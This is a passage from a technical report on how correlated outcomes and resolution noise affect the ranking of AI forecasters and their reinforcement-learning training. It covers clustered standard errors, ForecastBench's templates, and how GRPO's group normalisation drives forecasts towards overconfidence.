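The theorem's constants also make it a poor guide to how many questions are needed. With 20 candidates, a 5% risk of failure and ε = 0.1, which is a very loose standard, it requires about 320,000 events even when b = 1. *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters* shows that picking the highest score requires at most about 1,200 events if forecasters are honest and events are independent. Both figures are this report's own arithmetic from the two formulas. The theorem is useful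 for showing how the requirement grows with b, and that c must be small.

The limit on c corresponds to the floor for a single block. In the proof, a total score over m events can differ from its expected value by mc plus a term proportional to b√m. Dividing by m gives the average score, and as m grows, the second term shrinks toward zero but c remains. In the coin model of Paleka and colleagues, the other flips can move the probability of heads from one-half almost to two-thirds, so with b = 1 the smallest possible c is about 1/6. The guarantee would then apply only for ε above 3 (own arithmetic). Two forecasters' accuracies can never differ by more than 1, so the guarantee tells us nothing in this case, which is correct because the flips contain only one hidden event.

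### Clustered standard errors

In practice nobody knows r, so analysts estimate the extra noise from the scores. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends *clustered standard errors*, a method from the social sciences. The analyst sorts the questions into clusters, takes each paired score difference D, subtracts the overall average D̄, and adds up the deviations within each cluster before squaring:

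SE² = (1/n²) × Σ over clusters (Σ over questions in the cluster (D − D̄))².

If the deviations in a cluster tend to have the same sign, their sum is large and the standard error increases. If they are unrelated, the result is close to the ordinary standard error. Because the formula uses paired differences, the result depends on the direction of the forecasters' errors as well as the correlation between outcomes.

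Miller, who works at Anthropic, applied the single-model version to the company's models on three benchmarks. DROP and RACE-H contain several questions about each passage, while MGSM repeats the same maths problems in several languages. The last column shows effective sample sizes calculated for this report from his ratios.

| Benchmark | Questions | Clusters | Clustered ÷ ordinary standard error | Effective sample size |
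|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 3.05 | about 1,030 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 1.10 | about 2,890 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 1.88 | about 710 |

DROP has almost three times as many questions as RACE-H but gives less precision. Miller advises reporting the number of clusters next to the number of questions. *evalci* (2026) introduces a software library for such calculations and argues that evaluators already have the statistical methods but lack a standard tool for applying them.

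Clustering works well for DROP because each question belongs to one passage and there are hundreds of passages. Forecasting questions are harder to sort. A question about American tariffs on Chinese steel could belong in a cluster on trade policy, China or the steel industry, and events in any of these areas could correlate its outcome with those of other questions. An election may affect every cluster, which would break the assumption that clusters are independent.

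The method also fails if the analyst responds by making the clusters very large. If all the questions are in one cluster, their deviations sum to zero, so the formula gives a standard error of zero. A researcher with one election in the data therefore can't estimate from those data how much the election mattered. With ten clusters the estimate is usable but rough, and the 5% significance threshold should be about 2.26 standard errors instead of 1.96 (own arithmetic).

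### Resampling whole blocks

Another way to estimate the noise is the *bootstrap*, which builds thousands of artificial question sets by drawing questions at random from the results, with replacement, and measures how much the average score varies among them. Drawing questions one at a time breaks up groups that share a cause and makes the estimated variation too small, a problem that can be addressed by drawing each group as a block. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), which presents the forecasting benchmark Prophet Arena, gives a bootstrap algorithm that draws single data points. It also reports that the order of the top five models stayed the same when the mix of event categories changed. This is evidence that no single category decides the ranking, but it doesn't show whether the ranking would have changed if a shared cause had turned out differently.

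A time series of scores has no natural blocks, so analysts resample overlapping stretches of several months. *Leakage-Aware Benchmarking of LLM Forecasting* (2026) did this for 36 monthly scores of a system that ranks macroeconomic factors. Resampling single months gave a 95% interval of −0.023 to 0.282 for the average score, three-month stretches gave 0.013 to 0.268, and six-month stretches gave 0.039 to 0.228. Longer stretches gave narrower intervals because a good month was slightly more likely to be followed by a bad one, with a correlation of −0.14.

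The first interval includes zero and the other two do not, so someone looking for a significant result could pick the longer stretches. The paper still treats its result cautiously, citing the small number of months and a separate test with a p-value of 0.11. That caution seems right, because the interval narrowed by 38% with six-month stretches, while a correlation of −0.14 between neighbouring months would narrow it by only about 12% (own arithmetic). Thirty-six months contain only six separate stretches of that length, and a bootstrap with so few blocks tends to understate the noise.

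### Weights, chosen questions and separate periods

Metaculus proposes giving related questions less weight. In a group of N logically related questions, such as whether a number will exceed 0, 1 or 2, each gets a weight of

log₂(N + 1)/(N + 1).

Metaculus counts three such questions as 1.5 in total, and 64 questions on which team will win a basketball championship as about six. It gives a question a weight of ½ the second time it is asked, ⅓ the third time, and so on. It uses its judgement to weight questions that are merely similar.

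For 15 questions the formula gives a total weight of 3.75, which equals the effective sample size at r = 0.21. The implied r is 0.5 for three questions and 0.16 for 64 (own arithmetic). The formula therefore implies weaker correlation in larger groups, and a group's total weight keeps growing slowly as questions are added, whereas a constant r would cap it. Weaker correlation in larger groups is plausible for questions about a championship but less so for questions about mpox.

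The weights considerably changed the rankings of forecasting bots in a Metaculus tournament that began in July 2024. One bot rose from 13th to 6th place because it had done badly on three questions about geomagnetic storms, which now counted as 1.5 questions. Another fell from 18th to 36th, although it had answered more than 100 questions. Metaculus takes the size of these moves as a sign of how much noise remained.

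Metaculus acknowledges that its question weights are partly subjective, and planned to set them when each question opens so that nobody can choose them to suit the results. The weights work even with only a few groups of correlated questions, where clustered standard errors are unreliable. But a question gets the same weight whichever forecasters are being compared, even though the noise it adds to the comparison depends on how those forecasters' errors correlate.

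Organizers can also avoid related questions from the start. According to *Q1 AI Benchmarking Results*, Metaculus staff picked 100 questions by hand for a contest between bots and professional forecasters in early 2025, aiming to cover different themes and avoid correlated resolutions. Ninety-six of the questions were usable. Picking questions by hand takes staff time and keeps the set small, and staff can only avoid the connections they foresee.

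Even questions on varied topics can have correlated outcomes if they cover the same period. Metaculus scored bots on 297 questions in its spring 2026 season, all resolving between January and May, so a financial crash in those months could have affected many of them. Paleka and colleagues recommend testing forecasters in several separate periods. They add that the forecast dates must change as well as the resolution dates, so that the 2024 election is still uncertain in only one of the periods. In the 80%/20% example, someone who bets on one winner in each of three such periods beats the honest forecaster overall only by guessing all three elections correctly, which happens one time in eight (own arithmetic).

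Results from separate periods can also be used to check the error bars. *AI Forecasting in 2026* collects four quarterly comparisons of bots with Metaculus's professional forecasters, made with essentially the same method.

| Quarter | Bots' score against professionals | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
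| Q2 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |

The four quarterly results vary about as much as their intervals imply. Their standard deviation is 5.2, and the average standard error within a quarter is about 5.1 (own arithmetic). If shared causes had added much noise not captured in the intervals, the results would vary more. This suggests that the hand-picked questions were close to independent, though four quarters are too few to rule out a moderate amount of extra noise, and the bots also changed between quarters.

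### Templates in ForecastBench

*ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) is one of the best-known benchmarks for forecasting by language models. Half of its standard questions come from prediction markets and similar platforms. A program generates the other half by filling in templates from datasets, and each of these questions asks for forecasts at eight dates, from seven days to ten years ahead. The benchmark also pairs questions and asks for the probability of each combination of outcomes, such as both events happening or only the first. Each question set involves about 11,250 forecasts, according to a ForecastBench presentation (2025).

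These forecasts depend on far fewer outcomes. The 250 market questions have one resolution each and the 250 dataset questions have eight each, for a total of 2,250 resolutions (own arithmetic). The combinations pair questions from the same set, so those resolutions also determine their answers.

Outcomes on the eight dates are not independent either. In one template, the question is whether a share price will be higher on the resolution date than on the day the forecast is due, so a jump in the first week affects all eight answers. Suppose prices follow a random walk, with rises and falls equally likely, and one model's probabilities are always a few points higher than another's. The eight questions about one share then count as about three independent questions.

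Questions about different shares over the same dates have correlated answers because share prices tend to move with the market. If returns have a correlation of 0.3, the yes/no answers have a correlation of 0.19, and 50 such questions are equivalent to about five independent ones (own calculation). Another question template asks whether the temperature at a French weather station will be higher on the resolution date than on the due date, and a cold front could make most of those answers no at once.

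Karger and colleagues limit the problem by drawing questions equally from each source. Otherwise, half the questions would come from a database of armed conflicts and protests, which accounts for 3,220 of the 6,435 in the bank. They also release a new set every two weeks, so the luck of one start date averages out over the year. In 2026 the benchmark still combined market questions with questions generated from datasets, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that republishes its results. The benchmark now adjusts scores for difficulty, which makes different sets easier to compare but doesn't remove the luck shared by questions in the same set.

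The blog post *The copier line* points out that ForecastBench's overall score is a simple average of the market and dataset scores, so the superforecasters' 57 resolved market questions together weigh as much as their 521 dataset questions. If all 578 questions were independent and equally noisy, this average would be only as precise as a simple average over 206 questions. But if the 521 dataset questions carry only as much information as about 57 independent ones, equal weights give the most precise average (own arithmetic).

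Asking for several forecasts of one event creates a stronger form of the dependence found across ForecastBench's eight dates. *LEAF* (2026), another benchmark, scores each model at six points between the start of a question and its resolution, so all six forecasts share one outcome. If one model gives a higher probability than its rival at all six points, it scores better every time if the event happens and worse every time if it doesn't, so the six comparisons are close to a single one.

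### Shared causes in generated questions

Bosse and colleagues list independent outcomes among the qualities a question set should have. They designed their question generator partly to avoid templates, which they think produce highly correlated or fairly trivial questions. Their system starts from news articles and company reports, writes questions with the help of web searches, and removes duplicates. To check the result, they sorted the 1,499 questions into 12 topics and had a language model rate the similarity of 15 random pairs from each topic. The model rated 70% of the pairs completely different and 2% quite similar, and found no duplicates.

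This check shows that the questions ask about different things, but their outcomes can still have a common cause. Three questions in the weather topic ask whether the 2025 Atlantic hurricane season will have at least 15 named storms, at least four major hurricanes, and a total energy above a certain level. An active season makes a yes more likely on all three. The 121 questions on Gaza diplomacy include whether militants will release ten hostages alive under a negotiated deal and how many aid trucks will enter, and a ceasefire would affect both. But the weather topic also contains a question about solar flares, which are unrelated to hurricanes, so treating each topic as a block would overstate the correlation in places.

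When topics are large, even a very small correlation can greatly reduce the effective sample size. For blocks of unequal size, the m in the formula becomes the sum of the squared block sizes divided by n, which is 181 for these 12 topics. If score differences within a topic had an average correlation of 0.01, the 1,499 questions would count as about 540 independent questions, or about 150 if the correlation were 0.05 (own arithmetic).

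Bosse and colleagues report a bootstrap with 10,000 iterations and mention no grouping by topic. OpenAI's GPT-5 beat the smaller GPT-5 Mini in 99.1% of the resampled sets. A correlation of 0.01 within topics would lower that figure to about 92% (own arithmetic). Google's Gemini 3 Pro came first in every resampled set, so its lead over the other models is much more secure. However, all the questions resolved within the same eleven weeks, and measuring how much the ranking depended on events in that period would require a second set of questions from another period.

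## What outcome noise does to reinforcement learning

Developers can train a model with the same scores that tournament organisers use to rank forecasters. They use the scores to make a small update to the model after every batch of questions, so noise in the resolutions affects each update.

### One training step

Turtel and colleagues trained their model on Polymarket questions with several methods, including *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), a common way of training language models. For each question, the model writes four rollouts. The reward is again the negative Brier score, and each rollout's advantage is its reward minus the mean reward of the four. The update makes rollouts with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely, in proportion to the advantage. Standard GRPO also divides by the spread of the group's rewards. The examples below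 omit that step because it has side effects of its own.

Suppose the rollouts give 50%, 60%, 70% and 80%, and the evidence supports 60%. The advantages are as follows (own arithmetic).

| Forecast | After a yes | After a no | Expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −0.115 | +0.185 | +0.005 |
| 60% | −0.025 | +0.075 | +0.015 |
| 70% | +0.045 | −0.055 | +0.005 |
| 80% | +0.095 | −0.205 | −0.025 |

As before, the 60% forecast is best on average but never ranks first on a single resolution. After a yes resolution, the update makes that forecast less likely. The 80% rollout has the worst expected advantage, at −0.025, but the standard deviation of its advantage is 0.147, about six times as large.

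### What a group baseline removes

MacKay's split of the Brier score into entropy, exposure and penalty shows what subtracting the group's mean does. If q̄ is the mean forecast in the group, a rollout with forecast q has the advantage

2(X − p)(q − q̄) − [(q − p)² − average penalty in the group].

The entropy cancels, so hard questions no longer get lower rewards than easy ones. The first term is outcome noise, which grows with the rollout's distance from the group's mean forecast. The bracket compares the rollout's penalty with the group's, which is what the developer wants to reward. If all four rollouts give 80%, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question, however wrong 80% is. Training on these advantages can therefore correct a bias only while the model's rollouts still differ.

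*Luck Is Not Skill* (Sakib, 2026) measures the *luck share*, the fraction of the variance in rewards on one question that comes from random events outside the model. If a rollout is equally likely to give any of the four forecasts above, the luck share is 64%. Subtracting the group's mean reward removes all of this variance, because every rollout faces the same resolution. But most of the remaining variance is also luck. About 35% of the original variance arises because a yes resolution favours high forecasts and a no favours low ones, and less than 1% comes from differences in the rollouts' expected rewards (own arithmetic). Sakib also warns that the remainder is not pure skill.

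Sakib studied agents that use office software, where the trainer can choose whether all rollouts in a group meet the same random faults. Sharing the faults adds no bias to the update if the trainer only subtracts a mean. It makes comparisons between rollouts less noisy, but it can make the update noisier. In one example, a model chooses between two actions and a grader wrongly fails a tenth of the successes. Applying the same grading error to all eight rollouts reduced the variance of reward differences by 9% but more than doubled the variance of the update. But for a 2-billion-parameter agent, sharing the faults reduced the update's variance at all eight checkpoints tested.

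Forecasting is closer to the example than to the measurements. Suppose the rollouts' forecasts follow a normal curve centred on 60%, with a standard deviation of 10 points, the evidence supports 60%, and the update can move the centre. When all the rollouts share one resolution, the update has 1.4 times the variance it would have if each rollout were scored on its own independent resolution, for a group of four, and 4.3 times for a group of 16 (own arithmetic). The effects of independent resolutions would partly cancel within the group, but a shared yes pushes the centre up in every comparison. The developer can't give each rollout its own resolution because each event happens only once.

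### More rollouts or more questions

The update on one question is noisy for two reasons. The rollouts are a random sample of what the model might have written, and the resolution is a single draw. In the normal-curve example, with G rollouts, the variance of the estimated slope of the reward is approximately

0.96 + 1.92/(G − 1).

The first term is outcome noise and the second is rollout noise. Increasing the number of rollouts from four to 16 reduces rollout noise from 0.64 to 0.13. Outcome noise stays at 0.96 regardless of the number of rollouts, and only more questions can average it out.

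A developer who can run 1,024 rollouts could use 256 questions with four rollouts each or 64 questions with 16 each. The average update has about 2.7 times as much variance under the second plan (own arithmetic). *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (2026) finds the same pattern for language-model training in general, both in theory and in measurements that compare one rollout per prompt with eight. With one rollout per prompt, there is no group average to use as a baseline, so the paper's method estimates the baseline from the model's internal states.

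A baseline estimated before the event cannot account for how the question happens to resolve. In the four-rollout example, such a baseline would be the expected reward, −0.255. After a yes, all four rollouts would then have positive advantages, from 0.005 to 0.215, and the update would reinforce whatever the model wrote. Even so, 1,024 questions with one rollout each and a perfect baseline of this kind would give an update with about 40% less variance than 256 questions with four rollouts each and a group mean (own arithmetic). That comparison assumes the developer has 1,024 resolved questions. If the developer has more computing power than questions to use it on, extra rollouts per question still help, but only with the second term.

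Reusing questions adds no new resolutions. Turtel and colleagues showed the model each question only once, because further passes led to severe overfitting, in which the model learned how those particular events had turned out. *AlphaBet* (2026) describes using one resolution to reward forecasts made at several dates before the event. If the evidence supports 50% at the first date and either 20% or 80% at the second, the outcome noise at the two dates has a correlation of 0.8 (own arithmetic). *AlphaBet* reports consistent gains over training on a single date. Practice on more varied evidence may explain these gains better than reduced outcome noise does.

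### Why the expected update is right

GRPO builds on REINFORCE, a method that multiplies each rollout's reward by the gradient of the logarithm of that rollout's probability. The gradient is the direction in which changing the parameters raises that logarithm fastest. Nothing the model writes affects whether the event happens, so averaging over the resolution replaces each reward with its expected value,

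−p(1 − p) − (q − p)².

The first term is the same for every rollout. Rewarding all possible rollouts equally has no effect on average, since their probabilities must still add up to one. The expected update is therefore the same as if the developer knew the hidden probability and used −(q − p)² as the reward. Sakib notes that subtracting a mean that includes the rollout's own reward multiplies the expected update by (G − 1)/G. With four rollouts, this factor is three quarters, which has the same effect on average as a slightly lower learning rate.

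Antunes, Schmith and colleagues (2026), in *Narrow Decision Models*, give a short identity that links REINFORCE directly to the Brier score. It applies to a model that chooses an answer instead of writing down a probability, so its forecast q is the probability with which it chooses yes. The reward is 1 for a correct choice and 0 for a wrong one, minus the probability the model gave to that choice. Choosing yes therefore earns X − q, and choosing no earns (1 − X) − (1 − q) = q − X. Writing ∇ for the gradient and treating the rewards as fixed numbers, the expected REINFORCE update is

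q(X − q)∇ln q + (1 − q)(q − X)∇ln(1 − q)
= (X − q)∇q + (X − q)∇q
= 2(X − q)∇q
= −∇(q − X)².

This is the direction that lowers the Brier score fastest. Antunes and colleagues describe it as half the gradient because they sum the squared error over all the options, which doubles the score for a yes/no question. Averaging over the resolution as well gives 2(p − q)∇q, which moves the forecast towards the hidden probability whether it is too high or too low.

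Antunes and colleagues treat the identity as a reason not to use reinforcement learning when the correct answer is known, because training directly on the Brier score reaches the same optimum without the noise from sampling answers. Their task is routing court documents, where the label is usually a fact about the document. A developer could also train directly on the Brier score for a resolved forecasting question, but the label would still be one draw from an uncertain event, so the outcome noise would remain. This method also wouldn't directly teach the model which searches to run or how to reason before it gives a probability.

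### How slowly a bias becomes visible

The Brier reward −(q − X)² has a slope of 2(X − q), which says how much the reward would change if the forecast rose slightly. If every forecast is too high by d, the slope averages −2d, so it points the right way. Its standard deviation on one question is 2√(p(1 − p)), and it takes

N = 4p(1 − p)/d²

independent questions for the average slope to be two standard deviations from zero. When the hidden probabilities are 50%, this is 100 questions for a bias of 10 percentage points, about 1,100 for 3 points and 10,000 for 1 point. These counts include outcome noise only. With four rollouts per question, spread as in the normal-curve example, the 10-point bias takes about 170 questions (own arithmetic).

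Comparing the scores of a forecaster who is 10 points off with those of a perfect one takes 400 questions to reach two standard deviations, four times as many as the update needs. Suppose the evidence supports 50% and the model gives 60%. The update uses only the expected slope of the score at 60%, which is 0.2 in size. The score comparison uses the average slope between 60% and 50%, which is only 0.1 because the slope shrinks steadily to zero at 50%. The noise per point moved is the same everywhere, so the comparison has half the signal for the same noise and needs four times as many questions.

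*Do Your Own Research* (Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues, 2026) trained a forecasting agent in a single pass over more than 2,100 resolved Polymarket questions. If those questions were independent, a shared bias of about 2 percentage points would reach two standard deviations by the end of the pass. With the 10,000 Polymarket questions that Turtel and colleagues used, a bias of 1 point would do so (own arithmetic).

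Training adjusts the model slightly after each batch, without first collecting enough outcomes for the slope to reach two standard deviations, and steps in wrong directions tend to cancel. *Future-as-Label*, by Turtel and colleagues, uses batches of 32 events with four rollouts each, so 128 rollouts share 32 resolutions. That run used the log score, but with a Brier reward and the same spread of rollouts as before, the slope estimated from such a batch would have a standard deviation of about 0.23 (own arithmetic). This is slightly more than the slope of 0.2 that a 10-point bias produces, so a single update would often move the model in the wrong direction.

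The step size then determines how much noise stays in the model. Suppose each question moves all forecasts by 1% of the gap between the forecast and the resolution. A shared bias halves every 69 questions, but the forecasts keep fluctuating around the right level with a standard deviation of 3.5 points. If each question moves them by 0.1% of the gap instead, the standard deviation falls to 1.1 points, but halving the bias takes about 690 questions (own arithmetic).

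In *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, Levy (2026) tested how outcome noise affects training on a task where the right number is known. The questions were school maths problems with answers between 25 and 75. In one version, a 1.5-billion-parameter model earned more reward the closer it came to the true answer. In another, a weighted coin flip replaced the true answer with a target of 100 or 0, so an answer of 40 had a 40% chance of becoming 100. A third version rewarded only the correct format. After 512 problems, the model trained on true answers was right about 75% of the time, and the one rewarded for format about 67.5%. The models trained on coin flips averaged about 65%, with a standard deviation of 2.5 points between runs. In two early runs that differed only in their coin flips, one model ended up close to the model trained on true answers and the other close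 to the one rewarded for format.

At this scale, the noise appears to have cancelled the whole benefit of training, but the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of noise. In a note added in October 2026, Levy says the runs divided each group's advantages by their standard deviation and that this probably weakened the outcome-based results. Also, 512 resolutions are not many for learning to solve maths problems that all have different answers.

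### Errors on particular kinds of question

The figure of 100 questions applies when every question shares the same bias. If a model's forecasts are 10 points too high on elections and 10 points too low on sport, the average slope over an equal mix of the two is zero. Detecting both errors takes about 100 independent elections and about 100 independent matches.

Some kinds of forecasting question have too few cases to learn from. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* calls this problem sparsity and gives the example of American presidential elections, which take place only every four years. Elections in other countries add cases, but the paper notes that their circumstances differ, so lessons from one country may not carry over to another.

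Correcting many kinds of question separately can make forecasts worse. Suppose a developer has 2,000 questions with hidden probabilities of 50%, and training shifts the forecasts on each kind of question by the average error observed on that kind. If all the questions count as one kind, noise in the correction adds a penalty of about 0.0001. With 20 kinds it adds 0.0025, and with 200 kinds of ten questions each it adds 0.025. Removing a 10-point bias lowers the penalty by only 0.01, so with 200 kinds the correction raises the penalty overall (own arithmetic).

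Training a language model on one kind of question can also change its forecasts on other kinds, which helps when the errors have a common cause. If a model trusts confident headlines too much, both elections and football matches can reveal this, and correcting the habit on one may improve forecasts on the other. How far such corrections carry over has to be measured, since it can't be derived from the arithmetic.

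When the signal is weak, a model may learn little more than one overall level. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* warns that outcome-only rewards may encourage models to give base rates under some training setups. Levy also trained models on resolved questions from Manifold and Metaculus, letting them look up old versions of Wikipedia articles, and the models consistently ended up giving 50% for every question. Levy blames the noise of training on outcomes alone. That is plausible, because a model whose confident forecasts are no better than guesses improves its Brier score by moving them towards 50%, and it can learn to do this from every question. Learning which questions deserve 80% takes many more resolved questions. The caveat about dividing advantages applies to these runs too.

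### Batches from one week

Questions that resolve in the same week can depend on the same few events. If each pair of outcomes in a batch of 32 has a correlation of 0.2, the batch is only as informative about a shared bias as 4.4 independent questions, by the effective-sample-size formula (own arithmetic). In a comparison of scores, forecast errors in different directions can cancel some of the shared noise. This doesn't happen in an update that raises or lowers all forecasts together, because the noise in the slope is 2(X − p) whatever the forecast was. An update that makes forecasts more extreme is less exposed because it raises those above 50% and lowers those below, so a surprise that produces many yeses supports some of the changes and counts against others.

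The order of the questions also matters. Turtel and colleagues trained in chronological order, so neighbouring batches also covered similar dates. Han and colleagues' live system, which keeps 500 questions a day, has to train in that order. With steps of 1% per question, as in the earlier example, the latest 500 questions have over 99% of the influence on the model's overall level (own arithmetic), so that level would depend almost entirely on one day's news. Smaller steps spread the influence over more days. Shuffling old questions would also mix the dates, but the model could then learn about an event from one question before forecasting it in another.

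Shuffling can't help if all the training data come from one unusual period. Developers often prefer questions about events after the model's knowledge cut-off, when its original training data end, because it may already know the answers to earlier ones. This can limit them to a short period. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* gives the example of a model trained on economic indicators from a boom, which may do badly in a downturn. Suppose that 50% of questions about whether an indicator will rise resolve yes over the long run, but 60% do so during the boom, and nobody could have foreseen the boom. The model will learn to give about 60%, and adding thousands of questions from the same months will only reinforce that estimate.

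### Credit for individual reasoning steps

A rollout may contain several searches and thousands of words of reasoning, but it gets only one reward. GRPO applies the same advantage to every word, so a careful check of the historical record gets the same credit as a poor assumption two paragraphs later.

Outcome noise makes it hard to tell which steps help, even when the rollouts differ in only one of them. Suppose the evidence supports 60%, and rollouts forecast 60% if they check the historical record and 70% if they skip it. The check improves the expected reward by 0.01. But 60% of the time the outcome is yes, and the rollouts that skipped the check score 0.07 higher, so on most questions like this one training makes a useful step less likely. When the outcome is no, the rollouts that made the check score 0.13 higher. These larger corrections outweigh the others in the long run, but it takes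 about 380 independent questions for the advantage of checking to reach two standard deviations (own arithmetic). The lower count for the slope does not apply, because the choice is between two whole forecasts 10 points apart.

Real rollouts differ in many steps at once, so a useless search also gets reinforced when it happens to be in the same rollout as a useful one. Sampling more rollouts per question can help, because the same search then appears both with and without the other. But more rollouts don't change which forecasts score better under the question's resolution.

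Maths problems give a more reliable reward than forecasting questions, because faulty reasoning rarely leads to the exact answer, whereas a badly reasoned forecast can be right by luck. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* lists rewards for poor reasoning among the main difficulties of training forecasters.

*Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* examined 150 rollouts by advanced agents on 30 Polymarket questions and verified by hand the errors it found, which included overstated evidence and changes in probability without enough support. Rollouts with errors predicted the right outcome about as often as rollouts without them. The paper's conclusion that outcomes cannot reveal errors in the process is too strong. Even if each agent is right 75% of the time, accuracy measured on 30 questions has a standard error of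 about 8 percentage points (own arithmetic), and the 150 rollouts share those 30 resolutions. Accuracy also stays the same when an error moves a forecast from 60% to 80%, because both forecasts favor the same outcome. The result does show that right-or-wrong scores on a sample of this size cannot identify faulty steps.

The same paper calculates how much noise a perfect judge of individual steps could remove. Such a judge would score each segment of a rollout by the expected final reward, given everything up to the end of that segment. Under the paper's theorem, using this score instead of the final reward leaves the expected update for the segment unchanged and removes the variance caused by whatever comes later, including the resolution. An imperfect judge still makes the update more accurate if the error it introduces is smaller than the reduction in standard deviation from a perfect judge.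 The theorem's comparison is with the raw final reward, though, and a group baseline already removes some of the same noise, so the gain over GRPO would probably be smaller.

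## How training can turn outcome noise into overconfidence

Outcome noise averages out in training because yes and no resolutions pull a forecast in opposite directions, and under a proper score the two pulls balance when the forecast equals the hidden probability. This balance fails if the training method rescales the reward by an amount that depends on the resolution, or if the developer trains the model again on a resolution it has already learned from. Adding more questions does not correct either error.

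### Dividing by the spread of rewards

Standard GRPO divides each rollout's advantage by the standard deviation of the rewards in its group. This step, *group normalisation*, keeps updates similar in size across questions.

With only two rollouts, dividing by the standard deviation gives one an advantage of +1 and the other −1, whatever the score. The higher forecast gets +1 if the outcome is yes and −1 if it is no, so if yes has probability p, its expected advantage is p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1. If the evidence supports 70%, a rollout that forecasts 99% therefore has an expected advantage of +0.4 when paired with one that forecasts the correct 70%.

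For larger groups, suppose that the forecasts lie close together around q, with a standard deviation of s. The slope of the Brier reward is 2(1 − q) after a yes and −2q after a no, so the expected slope without division is

p × 2(1 − q) − (1 − p) × 2q = 2(p − q),

which is zero at q = p. The rewards in the group have a standard deviation of about 2(1 − q)s after a yes and 2qs after a no. Dividing by these leaves a slope of 1/s after a yes and −1/s after a no, with an expected value of

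p/s − (1 − p)/s = (2p − 1)/s.

The update no longer depends on the forecast q. If the hidden probability is above 50%, the update raises the forecast however high it already is, and if the hidden probability is below 50%, the update lowers it. A proper score discourages exaggeration by penalizing a confident miss more than it rewards a confident hit, and the division removes that difference. The result has the same slope, up to a constant factor, as the improper rule that scores forecasters by the probability they gave to whatever happened. Switching to the log score doesn't help, because for every smooth proper score the slopes after a yes and a no are in the ratio 1 − q to q.

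The next table returns to the four rollouts from the earlier training example, where the evidence supports 60% (own arithmetic).

| Forecast | Expected advantage, undivided | Divided, after a yes | Divided, after a no | Expected advantage, divided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | +0.005 | −1.46 | +1.27 | −0.37 |
| 60% | +0.015 | −0.32 | +0.51 | +0.02 |
| 70% | +0.005 | +0.57 | −0.38 | +0.19 |
| 80% | −0.025 | +1.20 | −1.41 | +0.16 |

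Division makes 70% the favourite instead of 60%, and 80% goes from last place to second.

This false push is also much easier to learn than a real correction. When the hidden probabilities are 70%, the push is two standard deviations from zero after about 21 independent questions, while detecting a bias of 10 percentage points with an undivided update takes about 84 questions (own arithmetic).

Noise and division cause the problem only in combination. Division pushes forecasts towards 0 or 1, which does harm when the outcome is uncertain and the right forecast lies in between. On a maths problem the correct answer is certain, so p is 0 or 1 and the push is in the right direction.

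### How the error feeds on itself

Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, derive the bias without assuming that the forecasts lie close together. Leaving out a small constant that prevents division by zero, their approximation for a rollout's expected advantage is

p(r₁ − μ₁)/σ₁ + (1 − p)(r₀ − μ₀)/σ₀.

Here r₁ is the rollout's reward after a yes, and μ₁ and σ₁ are the mean and standard deviation of the model's rewards after a yes. The other three symbols are the same quantities after a no. Without σ₁ and σ₀, this would be the true advantage. *AlphaBet* shows that in large groups, training with the division is like training without it on a false hidden probability,

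p̃ = (p/σ₁) / (p/σ₁ + (1 − p)/σ₀).

When the forecasts are close together around q, the odds of the false target p̃ are the odds of p multiplied by the odds of q. Suppose the evidence supports 60% (p) and the model correctly forecasts 60% (q). Both have odds of 1.5, so the false target has odds of 2.25, or 69%. Once the model forecasts 69%, the target becomes 77%, and both keep rising towards 100%. If the evidence supports 50%, the target always equals the model's current forecast, so training doesn't correct a forecast of 90% (own arithmetic).

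Bereket and Leskovec calculated the bias numerically for an event with a probability of 70% and three versions of a model. The first spread its forecasts evenly between 1% and 99%, and its estimated advantages were accurate. The second concentrated its forecasts around 70%, and GRPO overestimated the advantage of higher ones. The third already gave forecasts near 100%, and the overestimate was larger. With a Brier reward and large groups, the false targets for these three versions are 70%, 79% and 98% (own arithmetic). A wide spread of forecasts does less to prevent the bias in small groups. With two rollouts, the higher forecast has an expected advantage of 2p − 1 whatever the two forecasts are.

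Division does not always make the target more extreme. If the evidence supports 60% but the model gives 30%, the false target is 39%, still below 50% (own arithmetic). For questions with several possible answers, *AlphaBet* shows that division can sharpen the forecast, flatten it or move probability from one answer to another. It always sharpens the forecast if the more likely answers also have smaller spreads of reward. The proof assumes that all rollouts found the same evidence, which is only roughly true of agents that run their own searches.

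### The experiments in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*

Bereket and Leskovec compared four training methods on two tasks, always with the negative log score as the reward. The methods were standard GRPO, GRPO without division by the group's standard deviation, *proximal policy optimisation* (PPO) and *REINFORCE leave-one-out* (RLOO). PPO subtracts a baseline that a separately trained model predicts, while RLOO subtracts the mean reward of the other rollouts in the group. Neither method divides by this standard deviation.

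The first task was artificial, so the true probabilities were known. Bereket and Leskovec gave each of 20 categories a random probability of a yes between 0 and 1, then generated 10,000 questions with one random answer each. They trained a table instead of a language model. For each category, the table learned how often to give each forecast from 1% to 99%.

For the second task, they trained Qwen3-4B, a language model with four billion parameters, on results from a large genetics experiment. Each question named a gene and used 15 marker genes to describe a pattern of gene activity. The model had to give the probability that turning down the named gene would strongly affect the pattern. Half the answers were yes, and the test used genes the model had not seen in training.

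The table shows two measures for each task. Calibration error is the average gap, across ten bins of forecasts, between the forecasts in a bin and how often the answer was yes. Ranking is the chance that a random yes question gets a higher forecast than a random no question, and random guessing would score 0.5.

| Method | Artificial: calibration error | Artificial: ranking | Genes: calibration error | Genes: ranking |
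|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.75 | 0.292 | 0.69 |
| GRPO without division | 0.002 | 0.82 | 0.036 | 0.72 |
| RLOO | 0.002 | 0.82 | 0.040 | 0.72 |
| PPO | 0.005 | 0.82 | 0.038 | 0.72 |

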